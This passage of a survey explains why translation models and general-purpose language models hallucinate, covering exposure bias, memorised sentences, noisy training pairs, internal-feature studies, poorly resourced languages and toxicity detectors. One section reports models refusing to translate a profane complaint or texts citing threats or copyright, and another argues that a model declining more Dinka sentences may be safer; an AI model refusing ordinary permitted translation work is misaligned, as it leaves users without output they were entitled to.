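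During standard training, the prefix always comes from the human translation, so the model learns to predict the fifth word, for example, after four correct ones. In use, the model has generated those four words itself, and some may be wrong. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and it could explain why one bad word leads to a whole bad sentence.

Wang and Sennrich tested the idea with a different training method, Minimum Risk Training. The model first goes through standard training. It then generates several translations of each training sentence itself (four, in this study), and the method compares them with the human translation. Training reduces the expected error, or risk:

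risk = Σ P(ỹ | x) · Δ(ỹ, y)

The sum runs over the model's own candidates ỹ. P(ỹ | x) is a candidate's probability, rescaled so that the candidates' probabilities add up to one, and Δ measures how far the candidate is from the human translation y. Because the model generates the candidates, their prefixes contain its own mistakes, which removes the mismatch.

They trained their own models on the same medical data as Müller and colleagues and tested them on the same unfamiliar subjects. Two native German speakers rated the translations. The table gives the share of translations on the unfamiliar subjects that were hallucinations, for the better of two versions of standard training and for standard training with Minimum Risk Training added.

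| Beam size | Standard training | Minimum Risk Training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 24% |
| 4 | 33% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 32% |

The method removed between a tenth and a fifth of the hallucinations. Exposure bias seems to be a real cause, but most hallucinations remained after its removal. BLEU on medical texts hardly changed, which may help explain why researchers disagreed about how much exposure bias matters. In a test on familiar material, there were almost no hallucinations to remove.

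The increase with beam size seems odd because a wider search should find better translations. To explain it, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to each word of the correct translation and to each word of unrelated medical sentences of the right length. The correct translation had a clear advantage only in the first few words. After that, the model gave the next word about the same probability in both cases.

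A hallucination that remains in the beam after the first few steps receives almost no further penalty. A narrow beam usually discards it early. A beam of 50 keeps many low-scoring beginnings, and some of them later overtake the correct translation. This explains at least part of the beam search curse. On medical sentences, the correct translation had a much larger lead at the start, so a hallucination rarely remained in the beam past the first few steps.

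Voita and colleagues provide independent support. In their experiments, Minimum Risk Training raised the source sentence's contribution to the model's predictions, most clearly when they gave the model an unrelated prefix. Replacing 10 percent of the target words with random ones during standard training also raised it. Both methods train the model on imperfect prefixes, and both made it depend less on the prefix.

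### Memorised sentences

Exposure bias affects every sentence, so it doesn't explain why an inserted token ruins only some of them. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) suspected that the fragile sentences were the ones the model had memorised. A model can learn a common type of sentence from many similar examples, but it may have only one example of a rare type, and then it can do little except store it whole.

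They measured memorisation by training ten models on different random subsets of a corpus of 160,000 German–English pairs from TED talks, with about 101,000 pairs in each. For each training sentence, they compared the models that had seen it with those that had not:

memorisation = average score with the sentence in training − average score without it

The score was chrF, which measures the overlap of character sequences with the human translation. A value near zero means the models translated the sentence equally well without having seen it. One of the highest values, 0.94, belonged to "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", because no model could have derived its translation, "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble", from other sentences in a collection of talks.

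Next, they took the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random ones from the rest, and added one token to the beginning of each, trying 30 common tokens in turn. The model hallucinated at least once on 51 of the memorised sentences, but on only 1 of the random ones. Out of 3,000 insertions in each group, 431 led to hallucinations in the memorised group and 1 in the random group.

The size of the difference depends on the measure of memorisation. It was 51 against 1 with chrF, 42 against 2 with BLEU, and 8 against 4 with a much cruder measure, the share of translations that exactly matched the human one. The memorised sentences are also unusual in other ways, with a lot of repetition and some arithmetic. This may be part of why they are fragile, and the experiment can't fully separate its effect from that of memorisation, but the gap measured with chrF is still very large.

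### Mismatched training pairs

Inserting tokens into the source is an artificial test. Raunak and colleagues call a hallucination "natural" if it occurs with an unaltered source, and they distinguish two types.

A **detached hallucination** is a fluent translation that is wholly or mostly unrelated to the source. One model translated a German sentence about the need for rigorous checks as "blood alone moves the wheel of history". This sentence would be alarming on a screen behind a speaker, but no list of banned words would block it.

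An **oscillatory hallucination** is an inadequate translation that repeats a phrase. In one example, a sentence about a factory reaching an output of 30 million pizzas became a rambling text about the US that kept repeating "has been".

They hypothesized that both types come from training pairs in which the two sentences do not belong together. Such pairs are common in data collected automatically from websites. To test this, they made four sets of 21,000 mismatched pairs, which differed only in whether the source or target sentences repeated. They added each set to the 160,000 clean pairs to train a separate model, and trained a fifth model on the clean pairs alone.

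They then had each model translate the same 21 German sentences and checked the output by hand. The results below are for translation into English, with the paper's percentages converted to numbers of sentences.

| Sources in the wrong pairs | Targets in the wrong pairs | Hallucinations | Oscillatory | Exact copies of a training sentence | BLEU on the normal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wrong pairs | No wrong pairs | 0 of 21 | 0 | 0 | 33.65 |
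| 21,000 different | 21,000 different | 7 of 21 | 0 | 0 | 33.75 |
| 21,000 different | 21, each used 1,000 times | 9 of 21 | 1 | 8 | 33.26 |
| 21, each used 1,000 times | 21,000 different | Not given | 16 | 0 | 34.03 |
| 21, each used 1,000 times | 21, each used 1,000 times | Not given | Not given | Not given | 33.89 |

Detached hallucinations appeared when the wrong pairs had many different sources, and were most frequent when those pairs shared a few targets. Oscillatory hallucinations appeared when a few sources each had many different targets. Translation from English into German produced fewer hallucinations, but the pattern was similar. The model with 21 repeated sources oscillated on 10 sentences, and the two other models that hallucinated did so on 3 and 2 sentences.

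One test sentence was "das ist eine unerfreuliche situation , die wir künftig vermeiden wollen", which means "this is an unpleasant situation that we want to avoid in future". The model trained on clean data translated it correctly. The model trained on data with 21 target sentences repeated a thousand times each output "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this". This was very probably one of the repeated targets, since eight of that model's nine hallucinations were exact copies of training sentences. The model trained with 21 repeated source sentences produced a different text about what the US "has been". The model trained with repeats on both sides output "that is what she said", presumably the wrong translation it had memorized for this sentence.

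These results make intuitive sense. If thousands of unrelated sources are all paired with one sentence about a football player, the model learns to produce that sentence for almost any input. If one source has a thousand different translations, no next word is much more likely than the rest, and the decoder may fall back on common phrases and repeat them. Raunak and colleagues offer a similar account in terms of the encoder and the decoder, but they did not examine the training process closely enough to confirm it. If a source is always paired with the same wrong translation, the model learns the wrong answer only for that source.

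The last column is the most worrying for anyone who buys or runs such a system, because BLEU hardly moved even though about 12 percent of the training data was wrong. This is partly due to the experiment's design. The clean pairs and the normal test came from TED talks, while the wrong pairs and the 21 sentences came from a different corpus, so a model could learn to hallucinate on one kind of text and translate normally on the other. The test score might have dropped more if the noise had been spread over all kinds of text. But real noise is not evenly spread either, and a good average score doesn't rule out a cluster of bad cases.

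The comment-moderation notice in the English–Chinese example above fits this explanation. It reads like standard website text, which a program collecting training data could easily pair with many unrelated English sentences. This is a guess, because Xu and colleagues do not trace the notice to the training data.

### How synthetic data spreads the fault

Developers often use one translation model to produce training data for another. In back-translation, they take text that exists only in the target language, have a model translate it into the source language, and add the resulting sentence pairs to the training data. In sequence-level knowledge distillation, a new model learns from translations by an existing model, called the teacher, rather than human translations. If the model that produces the data hallucinates, its hallucinations become training examples.

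Raunak and colleagues used their models for both purposes and counted the suspicious pairs with a program. The program took the 1 percent of pairs whose two sides were least similar in meaning and flagged those in which the translation repeated phrases more than its source did or was the model's output for more than one source.

| Wrong pairs in the existing model's training data | Flagged after distillation | Flagged after back-translation of 1 million sentences |
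|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | Not given |
| Different sources, different targets | 119 | 5,009 |
| Different sources, repeated targets | 688 | 7,280 |
| Repeated sources, different targets | 124 | 3 |
| Repeated sources, repeated targets | 136 | 12 |

The program flagged only 41 pairs in the original TED data, so distillation roughly tripled the number even with a clean teacher. The model trained on repeated targets did much worse in both procedures. In back-translation, over 176,000 of its million outputs were sentences it had also given for another source.

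The counts are rough. The program looked only at the bottom 1 percent of the million back-translations, so it could flag at most 10,000, and 7,280 may be far too low. It also missed most oscillatory output, and the small numbers for repeated sources do not mean that those models were safe. A further model trained on the synthetic data would plausibly hallucinate more, but Raunak and colleagues did not train one.

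### What the inside of the model shows

All these studies change the input or the training data and look at the output. Other studies have looked inside the network while it hallucinates, and their results support some of the explanations better than the rest.

The simplest explanation is that the model relies more on the prefix and less on the source. Voita and colleagues and Ferrando and colleagues both saw this, but they had supplied an unrelated or disturbed prefix themselves. When Xu and colleagues measured the source contribution in hallucinations that the English–Chinese model had produced by itself after a change to the source, it was, if anything, about 0.1 higher than in good translations.

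Two other patterns did distinguish the hallucinations. The source contribution came mostly from a few words, especially at the beginning of the sentence. It also stayed nearly the same from step to step, whereas in a normal translation the decoder draws on different source words as it moves through the sentence. The end-of-sentence marker supplied about the same share of the source contribution in hallucinations (10.8 percent) as in good translations (11.2 percent), although earlier researchers had suspected it of playing a special part after looking at attention weights.

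Both patterns also helped to identify natural hallucinations that people had labelled in English–Chinese and German–English output. The lack of movement was the more useful sign, so it is not just a by-product of misspelled input. "Ignoring the source" is therefore slightly inaccurate, because the decoder may rely heavily on a small, unchanging part of the source. The warning not to drive or use machines may be an example, since only the "not" was correct.

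Source contribution can still be useful despite this finding. Xu and colleagues measured it with LRP, and ALTI+ may give different values. Developers have also built detectors that use ALTI+.

Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, asked which component of the network fails. They trained an English–German model on news and gave it TED talks to translate. They then used a technique called probing, which tests how well the right German words can be predicted from the numbers at each layer.

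The encoder's initial word representations gave the right word 39.0 percent of the time for the talks as a whole and 28.6 percent of the time for the hallucinated sentences. After all six encoder layers, the figures were 43.4 and 31.5 percent. Most of the gap was therefore present before the encoder had combined the words into a sentence, which fits the idea that unfamiliar words are part of the problem.

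Within the decoder, Yan and colleagues attribute hallucination to cross-attention, which processes the source, rather than to self-attention, which processes the prefix. When they removed cross-attention from a layer, the difference between hallucinated and other sentences almost disappeared. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, in the last layer, accuracy without cross-attention fell to about 5 percent for all sentences, which leaves hardly any room for a difference.

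The way they selected sentences is also a problem. They counted a translation as hallucinated if it shared almost no words with the human one, which was true of 652 of 7,883 sentences. Some of these must be ordinary mistranslations or free but acceptable versions. One would also expect poor word prediction in sentences chosen because their words were wrong. Still, they agree with Xu and colleagues on the main point, that the fault seems to lie more in how the model represents and reads the source than in the prefix having too much influence.

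This reduces the role of exposure bias but does not contradict Wang and Sennrich. A poor reading of the source could produce the first wrong words, and a decoder not trained to recover from mistakes would then continue from them. Nobody has tested these two steps together.

### Which causes newer work still finds

These experiments used older, small encoder–decoder models. The Transformer in the memorisation study had 42 million parameters, and its whole corpus held only 160,000 sentence pairs. The percentages should not be applied to the much larger multilingual models and language models that translate today. Voita and colleagues found that models trained on more data use the source more, which is one reason to expect lower rates in these larger models.

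The explanations have held up better than the numbers, and recent work most often cites faulty training data. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) lists noisy web-scale data and brittle memorisation among the root causes of hallucination in language models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also names noise and rare cases, and still includes exposure bias. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) points to mismatches between source and target and to overfitting, in which a model fits its training data so closely that it performs poorly on anything new. *HIDE and Seek* (2025) includes problems with attention and concludes that data, architecture and the method of generating text act together.

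These works are indirect evidence about translation. They deal with language models in general, where "hallucination" often means a false statement about the world, and they mostly summarise earlier research. They include Raunak's causes, which shows that researchers still find them credible, but not that anyone has repeated the football-player experiment on a current system.

The closest modern parallel comes from a 2023 study, cited in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), in which language models had to decide whether a second sentence followed from a first. The models sometimes relied on whether the second sentence was familiar from their training data instead of on what the first one said.

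## Translation by general-purpose language models

The translation models discussed so far can only translate. A general-purpose language model learns from many kinds of text to predict the next piece, and further training makes it follow written instructions, called prompts. It translates when a prompt asks it to. This flexibility gives it more ways to go wrong. It may answer a question instead of translating it, apologise, add an explanation, or leave the sentence in its original language.

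### The source as part of a longer text

An encoder–decoder model receives the source separately from the translation it is writing. Most language models have no separate encoder. They process one long text, made up of the instruction, the source and the translation so far. With i for the instruction, the earlier formula becomes:

p(y | i, x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | i, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A general-purpose language model has to work out from the wording of its prompt which part is the instruction and which part is the text to translate. If a speaker asks, "Can anyone at the back hear me?", a German version of the question is a plausible continuation of the prompt, but so is "Yes, I can hear you", because answers often follow questions in ordinary text. Training on instructions makes the German version far more likely but does not rule out the answer.

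Researchers word their prompts to discourage models from adding text to the translation. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, told the models to provide only the translation. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, asked for a single line without explanations. In both studies, the models sometimes failed to follow these instructions.

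Wu and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure, two in which the model departs from the instruction and two in which it departs from the source text.

| Departure from | Kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Untranslated text | Instead of a Chinese translation, a model returned a tidier English version of an English chat message |
| Instruction | Wrong language | Instead of Japanese, a model wrote Chinese |
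| Source | Added content | "I got" a television box became "I bought" it on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site |
| Source | Repetition | After translating a hotel's location correctly, a model repeated one Chinese character over and over |

They call all four hallucinations. This is broader than the usual meaning, because an English sentence left untranslated adds nothing to the source. The audience can also spot that error at once, which they can't do with the invented shopping site.

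### M2M and ChatGPT in 2023

Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of the two types of system in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*. They tested M2M-100, a family of encoder–decoder models trained on 7.5 billion sentence pairs from the web, and SMaLL100, a small model that learned from the largest M2M model. The language model was ChatGPT, in the GPT-3.5 version available in March 2023.

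The largest part of the study covers more than 100 translation directions, but only for the encoder–decoder models. Guerreiro and colleagues found detached hallucinations using ALTI+, which requires access to a network's internal numbers that they did not have for ChatGPT. They found oscillatory hallucinations by counting repeated phrases. The table shows the average rates for unaltered Wikipedia sentences translated between English and 32 other languages.

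| Model | Parameters | Poorly resourced languages | Medium | Well-resourced languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 330 million | 2.35% | 0.055% | 0.005% |
| M2M, small | 418 million | 15.20% | 0.254% | 0.025% |
| M2M, medium | 1.2 billion | 12.53% | 0.110% | 0.010% |
| M2M, large | 12 billion | 11.22% | 0.034% | 0.000% |

A few translation directions with very high hallucination rates raise the averages for low-resource languages. The largest model's median rate was 2.19 percent. Larger models tended to hallucinate less, but SMaLL100 hallucinated less on these languages than models many times its size, though its translations were not necessarily better. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that its short decoder, with 3 layers instead of 12, makes it rely more on the encoder, and therefore on the source text. Its training also gave every language pair the same weight.

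Medical texts did not consistently produce more hallucinations than Wikipedia. This differs from the earlier experiments with small models trained on a single subject, probably because 7.5 billion sentence pairs from the web cover most subjects. Hallucinations were still linked to bad training data. More than one in eight of the hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic text, and the same toxic sentences appeared for several unrelated source sentences. Guerreiro and colleagues found exact copies in the web data used to build the training corpus. SMaLL100 had learned some of these sentences from its teacher model.

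In a smaller test, researchers had ChatGPT translate from English into 31 languages. They made the same small changes to the source texts as Xu and colleagues and looked for good translations that became very bad. ChatGPT's rate was 0.059 percent for low-resource languages, 0.183 percent for medium-resource ones and zero for high-resource ones. The largest M2M model's rates were 0.296, 0.017 and zero percent. These rates are based on very few cases (ChatGPT's 0.059 percent seems to correspond to about five outputs), so the ranking of the models means little.

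ChatGPT never got stuck repeating characters in this test, as the M2M models often did. When it failed, it wrote in the wrong language, wrote too much, or did not translate. In one case, it replied in Vietnamese that the sentence was English and therefore could not be translated into Vietnamese. In another, given a misspelled English sentence about sharks, it produced a Lithuanian version of the instruction, followed by the English sentence with its spelling corrected. The model evidently processed the source well enough to correct it, so a low source contribution is unlikely to explain the failure.

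Detached hallucinations also persisted. For example, a sentence about the use of Italian and Latin was translated into Croatian as a sentence about mysterious figures hiding behind the "Spartacist Alliance".

Most of ChatGPT's hallucinations disappeared when the researchers requested another translation. They had used its default settings, under which the model picks each piece of text partly at random, while the M2M models used beam search, which has no such randomness. Some of ChatGPT's failures may therefore have come from chance rather than a lasting fault. ChatGPT was also useful as a replacement when an M2M model hallucinated, and it almost eliminated repetition. But for languages with little or moderate training data, a newer dedicated translation model was generally a better replacement.

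### Well-resourced languages in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, leading language models hallucinated on almost none of the sentences in older test sets, so Wu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, built a harder test set called HalloMTBench. They tested 17 models and reported hallucination rates of about 33 to 58 percent for most, with one small model at 84 percent. These rates depend on how the researchers chose the sentences and don't describe ordinary use.

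The researchers had four commercial models translate about 4 million English sentences, each into one of 11 well-resourced languages. This produced about 16 million translations, which three other language models then screened. Professional linguists checked the translations that at least two of the three had flagged as hallucinations and kept 5,435. The researchers tested the 17 models only on the source sentences of those 5,435 translations.

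A rate of 33 percent therefore means that a model failed on a third of the sentences on which some model had already failed. The 5,435 confirmed cases among 16 million translations amount to about one in 3,000. This estimate is rough, and the true rate may be higher because the judges could have missed some cases, but it is much closer than 33 percent to the rate in everyday use.

Texts under 50 characters had the highest rate in the full collection, about 0.24 percent, or one in 400. The rate was lowest for texts of 100 to 499 characters and rose again for longer ones. Many subtitles are under 50 characters, so this matters for live events. Wu and colleagues suggest that short texts give the model too little context.

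Part of the effect may come from how they identified errors. Their printed example of Chinese in place of Japanese is a translation of "Small arms" followed by two dates. The characters are also normal Japanese, so the translation may be correct. This kind of confusion can arise more often in shorter texts, and wrong-language output made up about two thirds of the cases from two of the four original models. The ranking of the 17 models also needs some caution because two of the three best performers, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were among the judges.

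The failures varied by language and model. Portuguese accounted for 1,025 of the 5,435 cases and Chinese for 51. Models often wrote Spanish instead of Portuguese, or Chinese instead of Japanese. With Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max, 69 percent of cases were additions, which are harder for an audience to notice.

In May and June 2026, Bansal and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, along with the older GPT-4o and two dedicated translation services, Google Translate and Microsoft Translator. The test used 2,100 sentences about the COVID-19 pandemic, translated between English and 36 other languages. Every system produced understandable translations for the nine most widely used languages, which included French, Hindi and Swahili. Four people rated 42 of Gemini's translations from Hindi, giving them an average of 4.8 out of 5. At most one translation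 per rater counted as a critical error.

Some of the test sentences came from Wikipedia and other public sources, so they or their translations may have been in the models' training data. Most of the new language models were small, inexpensive versions, and both GPT-5.4 models ran without their reasoning step. The results therefore show that even modest models are good at translating well-resourced languages, but they do not show how often the strongest models of late 2026 hallucinate.

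*HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026) may offer a more direct measurement. Professional translators marked the hallucinated parts of translations in its 350,959 samples, which cover 38 language pairs. The collection is meant for training and testing detectors, so its share of hallucinations may not match the share in everyday use.

### Fabrication and explanation

Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, studied what language models add to translations in the commercial work of Language Weaver, a machine translation provider. They use the neutral term "overgeneration" for all extra content because some additions are useful and translators sometimes have to make them.

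The easiest cases to recognise are comments about the task. A model may begin with "Certainly!" before translating, or explain that the fraction "1/3" needs no translation. One model refused to translate a complaint about a file that would not open, in which the swear words were partly masked by asterisks. It apologised for not feeling "comfortable" with the profanity and offered to translate a politer version. If this appeared in subtitles, the audience would read the apology as the speaker's words. Models also refused to translate other texts, citing threats or copyright.

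Other additions are fluent and on topic. An English sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" became a Dutch sentence about North Korea's programme. In Italian, "a view of the sea" became a breathtaking view. Vasileva and Sim count both as fabrications, since the source mentions neither North Korea nor the quality of the view.

They contrast these with explicitation, which means spelling out something that the original audience would understand without help, as good human translators do. For example, a model expanded "NSW" to "New South Wales" for Italian readers, and turned "Al's was around the corner" into "Al's shop was around the corner".

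The distinction is less clear than these examples suggest. "Its" must refer to some country, and North Korea may well have been the right one. "Al's" could be a bar. In both cases, the model replaced something vague with something specific. Whether this helps or misleads depends on the rest of the text, so a reader can't tell from the sentence pair alone. A live system that translates one sentence at a time often lacks the context to make such additions safely.

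Software also has difficulty detecting small fabrications. Vasileva and Sim tested two detectors on 197 English–Italian translations, 22 of which contained one. The first, a model that estimates translation quality, found only 4 of the 22 but raised no false alarms. The second matched words between source and translation and flagged any two neighbouring words without a match. It found 17, and the five it missed were each a single word long. But it also flagged 59 translations with no fabrication. Only 3 of these were true explicitation, and the rest were mostly matching errors or free phrasing, as when one English verb needed three Italian words.

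### Internal features that start a translation

*Finding the Translation Switch* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines why a model that can translate sometimes fails to start. The group, which also built the Alibaba benchmark, studied the internals of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with about 2 billion parameters.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a much longer list, in which most entries are zero at any moment. Each entry, called a feature, ideally corresponds to something recognisable. With 16,384 features per layer, the researchers narrowed them down as follows:

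1. They gave the model 98 English–Chinese translation tasks and kept the features that were active in at least 60 percent of them. This left 1,004.
2. They turned each feature up and recorded how this changed the model's internal numbers.
3. They kept the features that pushed those numbers in almost the same direction as one another. This left 45.

They then changed the features while the model translated. Turning off the selected features in one late layer raised the hallucination rate by 48 percentage points. Doubling the strength of a single feature in an earlier layer lowered the rate.

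| From English into | Hallucinations, unchanged model | With one feature doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 19.2% | 10.4% |
| Japanese | 30.8% | 17.9% |
| Russian | 29.5% | 16.4% |
| Arabic | 42.5% | 29.5% |

The feature came from Chinese examples alone but worked for all four languages, so it seems to affect the task of translating rather than knowledge of Chinese. Doubling it also made the model more likely to begin with an opening such as "Translation:". For Arabic, the share of outputs with such an opening rose from 46 to 77 percent. Wu and colleagues argue that these words commit the model to the task. This is plausible, but Vasileva and Sim would count the opening itself as an overgeneration, and a subtitling system would have to remove it.

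Hallucination here includes refusals, empty output and text in the wrong language, as judged by another language model. The rates are also high partly because the model is small and had no special training in translation. After training on 20,000 randomly chosen sentence pairs, its rate for Chinese fell from 19.2 to 3.6 percent. When the researchers instead chose good pairs that activated the features least, it fell to 0.9 percent. Selecting pairs this way also helped a larger Gemma model, but not a larger model from Meta's Llama family, where random pairs had already reduced the rate from 10 to 0.2 percent. Ordinary translation training therefore removes most of these failures, and choosing the pairs by internal features adds a smaller improvement at best.

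### Poorly resourced languages

When a model barely knows a language, a missing start signal cannot be the whole problem. The model may write in a related language because it knows too little of the requested one. Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025), in *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting*, tested five language models on Sylheti, which has about 11 million speakers and which they classify as a dialect of Bangla. When translating into Sylheti, the models often used standard Bangla words. All five did better when translating from Sylheti.

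Every model translated better, without retraining, when the prompt included grammar rules, a dictionary and a request to check the result. Grok 3's score for matching words rose from 0.35 to 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of the dictionary came from the same collection as the test sentences, so the improvement may be smaller on other material.

Bansal and colleagues found a similar error with Kurdish. When asked for Kurmanji, GPT-5.4 and Gemini produced Sorani, although the two varieties use different scripts. GPT-5.4-mini correctly produced Kurmanji.

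The results were much worse for Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, and Kanuri, a language of the Lake Chad region. Hallucinations were common across the language models when translating from these languages into English, and in many cases covered the entire set of 104 sentences from medical conversations. Some outputs had no connection with the source, such as a remark that people have ten fingers and ten toes. Others were built around one word of the source, as when a Kanuri sentence about face masks in Panama became a sentence about the Panama Papers, the leaked files on offshore companies.

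Some of the output was hostile. GPT-5.4-mini turned a Dinka sentence about screening patients with fever into a claim that people are "lazy, foolish, and full of anger and hatred". Gemini turned a sentence about antiseptic soap into one saying that certain people "should be killed immediately", perhaps because the original mentioned the soap's "killing action". A profanity filter would probably let both through. Bansal and colleagues also report racist and sexist output, but they print no clear example of it and give no counts. Their evidence shows that a model from 2026 can produce such sentences from harmless health information, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

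Many hallucinations had religious themes. GPT-4o translated the Nigerian Fulfulde for "since you have a fever" as "Prepare your mat, we are about to pray." This may be because religious texts are among the few texts available in many small languages, but the study did not test that explanation.

The models also differed in whether they attempted a translation. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to translate 62 percent of the Dinka sentences, usually explaining that it lacked reliable knowledge of the language. Gemini returned nothing for 55 percent of the sentences it should have translated into Dinka. GPT-5.4 attempted all of them, but its Dinka scored only 3 out of 100 on BLEU, where anything below 10 is almost useless. For a live audience, a blank line is better than an invented threat, so a model that declines more often may be safer even though it covers fewer languages.

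Dedicated translation services still did better than general-purpose models for most poorly resourced languages. Google Translate usually scored highest, and Microsoft was far better than the rest at translating into Lingala, a language of central Africa. Few systems of either type translated well enough from English. Systems with somewhat better results can still make strange errors. Gemini's translations from Lingala averaged 3.6 out of 5, but it translated a statement that Pakistan would not evacuate its citizens from China as an announcement that Pakistan would launch a person into space with China.

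OpenAI's content filters blocked many translations from poorly resourced languages for reasons such as hate speech, although the original sentences were about a pandemic. For Lingala, they blocked about 27 percent of the sentences. Bansal and colleagues could not tell whether the models had produced hateful text or the filters had wrongly flagged harmless text.

In translation from Luganda, a language of Uganda, the filters blocked 381 sentences with GPT-4o, 383 with GPT-5.4 and 386 with GPT-5.4-mini. Three models are unlikely to produce hateful translations in such similar numbers, so the filters were probably reacting to the Luganda source. In translation from Nigerian Fulfulde, they blocked 91 sentences with GPT-5.4 and 558 with GPT-5.4-mini. Both models received the same source sentences, so the difference probably came from their translations.

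## Where offensive words come from and how often they appear

Bansal and colleagues found hostile sentences in translations of harmless health information, but they did not count them. Researchers at Meta have done most of the counting so far. Because nobody can read tens of millions of translations, they use automatic detectors, which also make mistakes.

### A bad equivalent or an extra word

Added toxicity can be a mistranslation or a hallucination. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a mistranslation from English into Catalan. The translation of "I'm a gangly child" was correct except that it had a vulgar insult, roughly "bastard", in place of "gangly".

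In the other, "I love being chubby" became a French sentence with *grosse* ("fat"), a blunt but recognisable translation of "chubby", followed by a vulgar word for the female genitals that has no counterpart in the English. The added word is a hallucination, though a much smaller one than the invented sentences in earlier examples. *Grosse* is usually an adjective, so the model may have added a noun to complete the French phrase. The ALTI+ estimates of source contribution are consistent with this reading, since the extra word depended more on the target prefix than the Catalan insult did.

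### A word list and a classifier

ETOX, the most widely used detector of added toxicity, comes from Meta's No Language Left Behind (NLLB) project. It uses lists of offensive words in 200 languages, including profanities, common insults, hate speech and sexual terms (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages*). Translators produced most of the lists from an English one, so they may miss insults that have no English equivalent.

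ETOX flags a sentence if an entry on its list appears there as a separate word, so "bass" and "assistant" do not trigger it. Anyone can look up which word caused a flag. But ETOX does not distinguish vulgar uses of a word from harmless ones, and it works less well in languages such as Chinese and Burmese, where spaces do not reliably separate words. Its first test was also weak, because the translation used to prepare the data could have added or removed insults. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) used English web comments that NLLB's own model had translated into the other languages, since no labelled comments existed for all 200.

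MuTox, a later detector, is a classifier that learns from labelled examples instead of looking up words. For *MuTox*, Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) had native speakers label short recordings in 30 languages, 20,000 each for English and Spanish and 4,000 for each of the others. An existing encoder turns a recording or a written sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small network converts those numbers into a score for how likely the sentence is to be toxic. Because the encoder gives sentences with similar meanings similar numbers across languages, the classifier can also score languages for which it has no labelled examples.

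The researchers compared the two detectors on automatic transcripts of the test recordings. Precision is the share of flagged utterances that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic utterances that the detector flags.

| Detector | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| ETOX | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| MuTox | about 0.3 (set in advance) | 0.58 |

F1, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.19 to 0.38. MuTox is clearly better, but at this setting about seven in ten of its alarms were false and it missed four in ten toxic utterances. ETOX found over 80 percent of profanities but did much worse on hate speech and threats, which often consist of ordinary words. In English, many of its false alarms came from mild insults such as "stupid" and "fool". In Mandarin and Urdu, it found no toxic utterances.

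These rates do not apply directly to subtitles. The researchers picked many of the recordings because a text detector had flagged their transcripts, so the collection contains far more borderline material than ordinary speech. MuTox can also work directly from sound, but it did worse that way in English. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random toxic utterance above a random harmless one, was 0.63 from sound and 0.75 from transcripts, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

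### 472,991 sentences about people

Ordinary test sentences seldom lead to offensive translations, so the 2022 study by Costa-jussà and colleagues used HolisticBias, a set of 472,991 English sentences built from templates such as "I am a [descriptor] parent" and "I hate [descriptor] parents". Nearly 600 descriptors cover 13 topics, including age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. ETOX flagged none of the English sentences, so any word it flagged in a translation counted as added toxicity.

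An NLLB model with 3.3 billion parameters translated the whole set into 164 languages, giving about 78 million translations. On average, ETOX flagged 0.36 percent of them, compared with 0.38 percent for a model with 600 million parameters.

The rates for individual languages ranged from 0 to 5 percent, but the upper limit is partly a result of how Costa-jussà and colleagues selected the languages. They removed those with rates above 5 percent, which they attributed to faulty word lists. They excluded Pangasinan and Igbo for this reason, and another 34 languages for technical reasons, mostly because the software could not separate their words properly. Removing the languages with high rates was sensible, but it means the study can't show whether any language really exceeds 5 percent.

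Of the remaining languages, 151 had rates below 1 percent. Six had rates above 2 percent: Luo, Tswana, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka, Indonesian and Tok Pisin. Four of these have little training data, but the study classes Indonesian and Tswana as well-resourced, which it defines as having at least a million sentence pairs.

Some of the high rates may still come from the lists. In Yoruba and Luo, most flagged words corresponded to fixed words in the templates, nearly always "worst", as in "I think disabled parents are the worst." The model may have translated "worst" with an insult, or the list may contain a normal word for "bad". The study's native speakers did not check either language, so the cause is unknown.

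The descriptor's topic also made a large difference.

| Topic of the descriptor | Flagged translations |
|---|---|
| Nonsense words | 3.0% |
| Sexual orientation | 1.5% |
| Gender and sex | 0.7% |
| Ability and disability | 0.4% |

The nonsense words, such as "blicket", "coodle" and "doff", are the most relevant to live subtitles, because a speech recogniser can also output a word that makes no sense in context. The model can't translate such a word, but it still has to write something after "I am a". It may sometimes treat the word as slang. "Doff" resembles *dof*, South African slang for "stupid", and the large model often translated it offensively, while the small one did not. Costa-jussà and colleagues suggest that this may be because the larger model is better at recognising misspelled slang.

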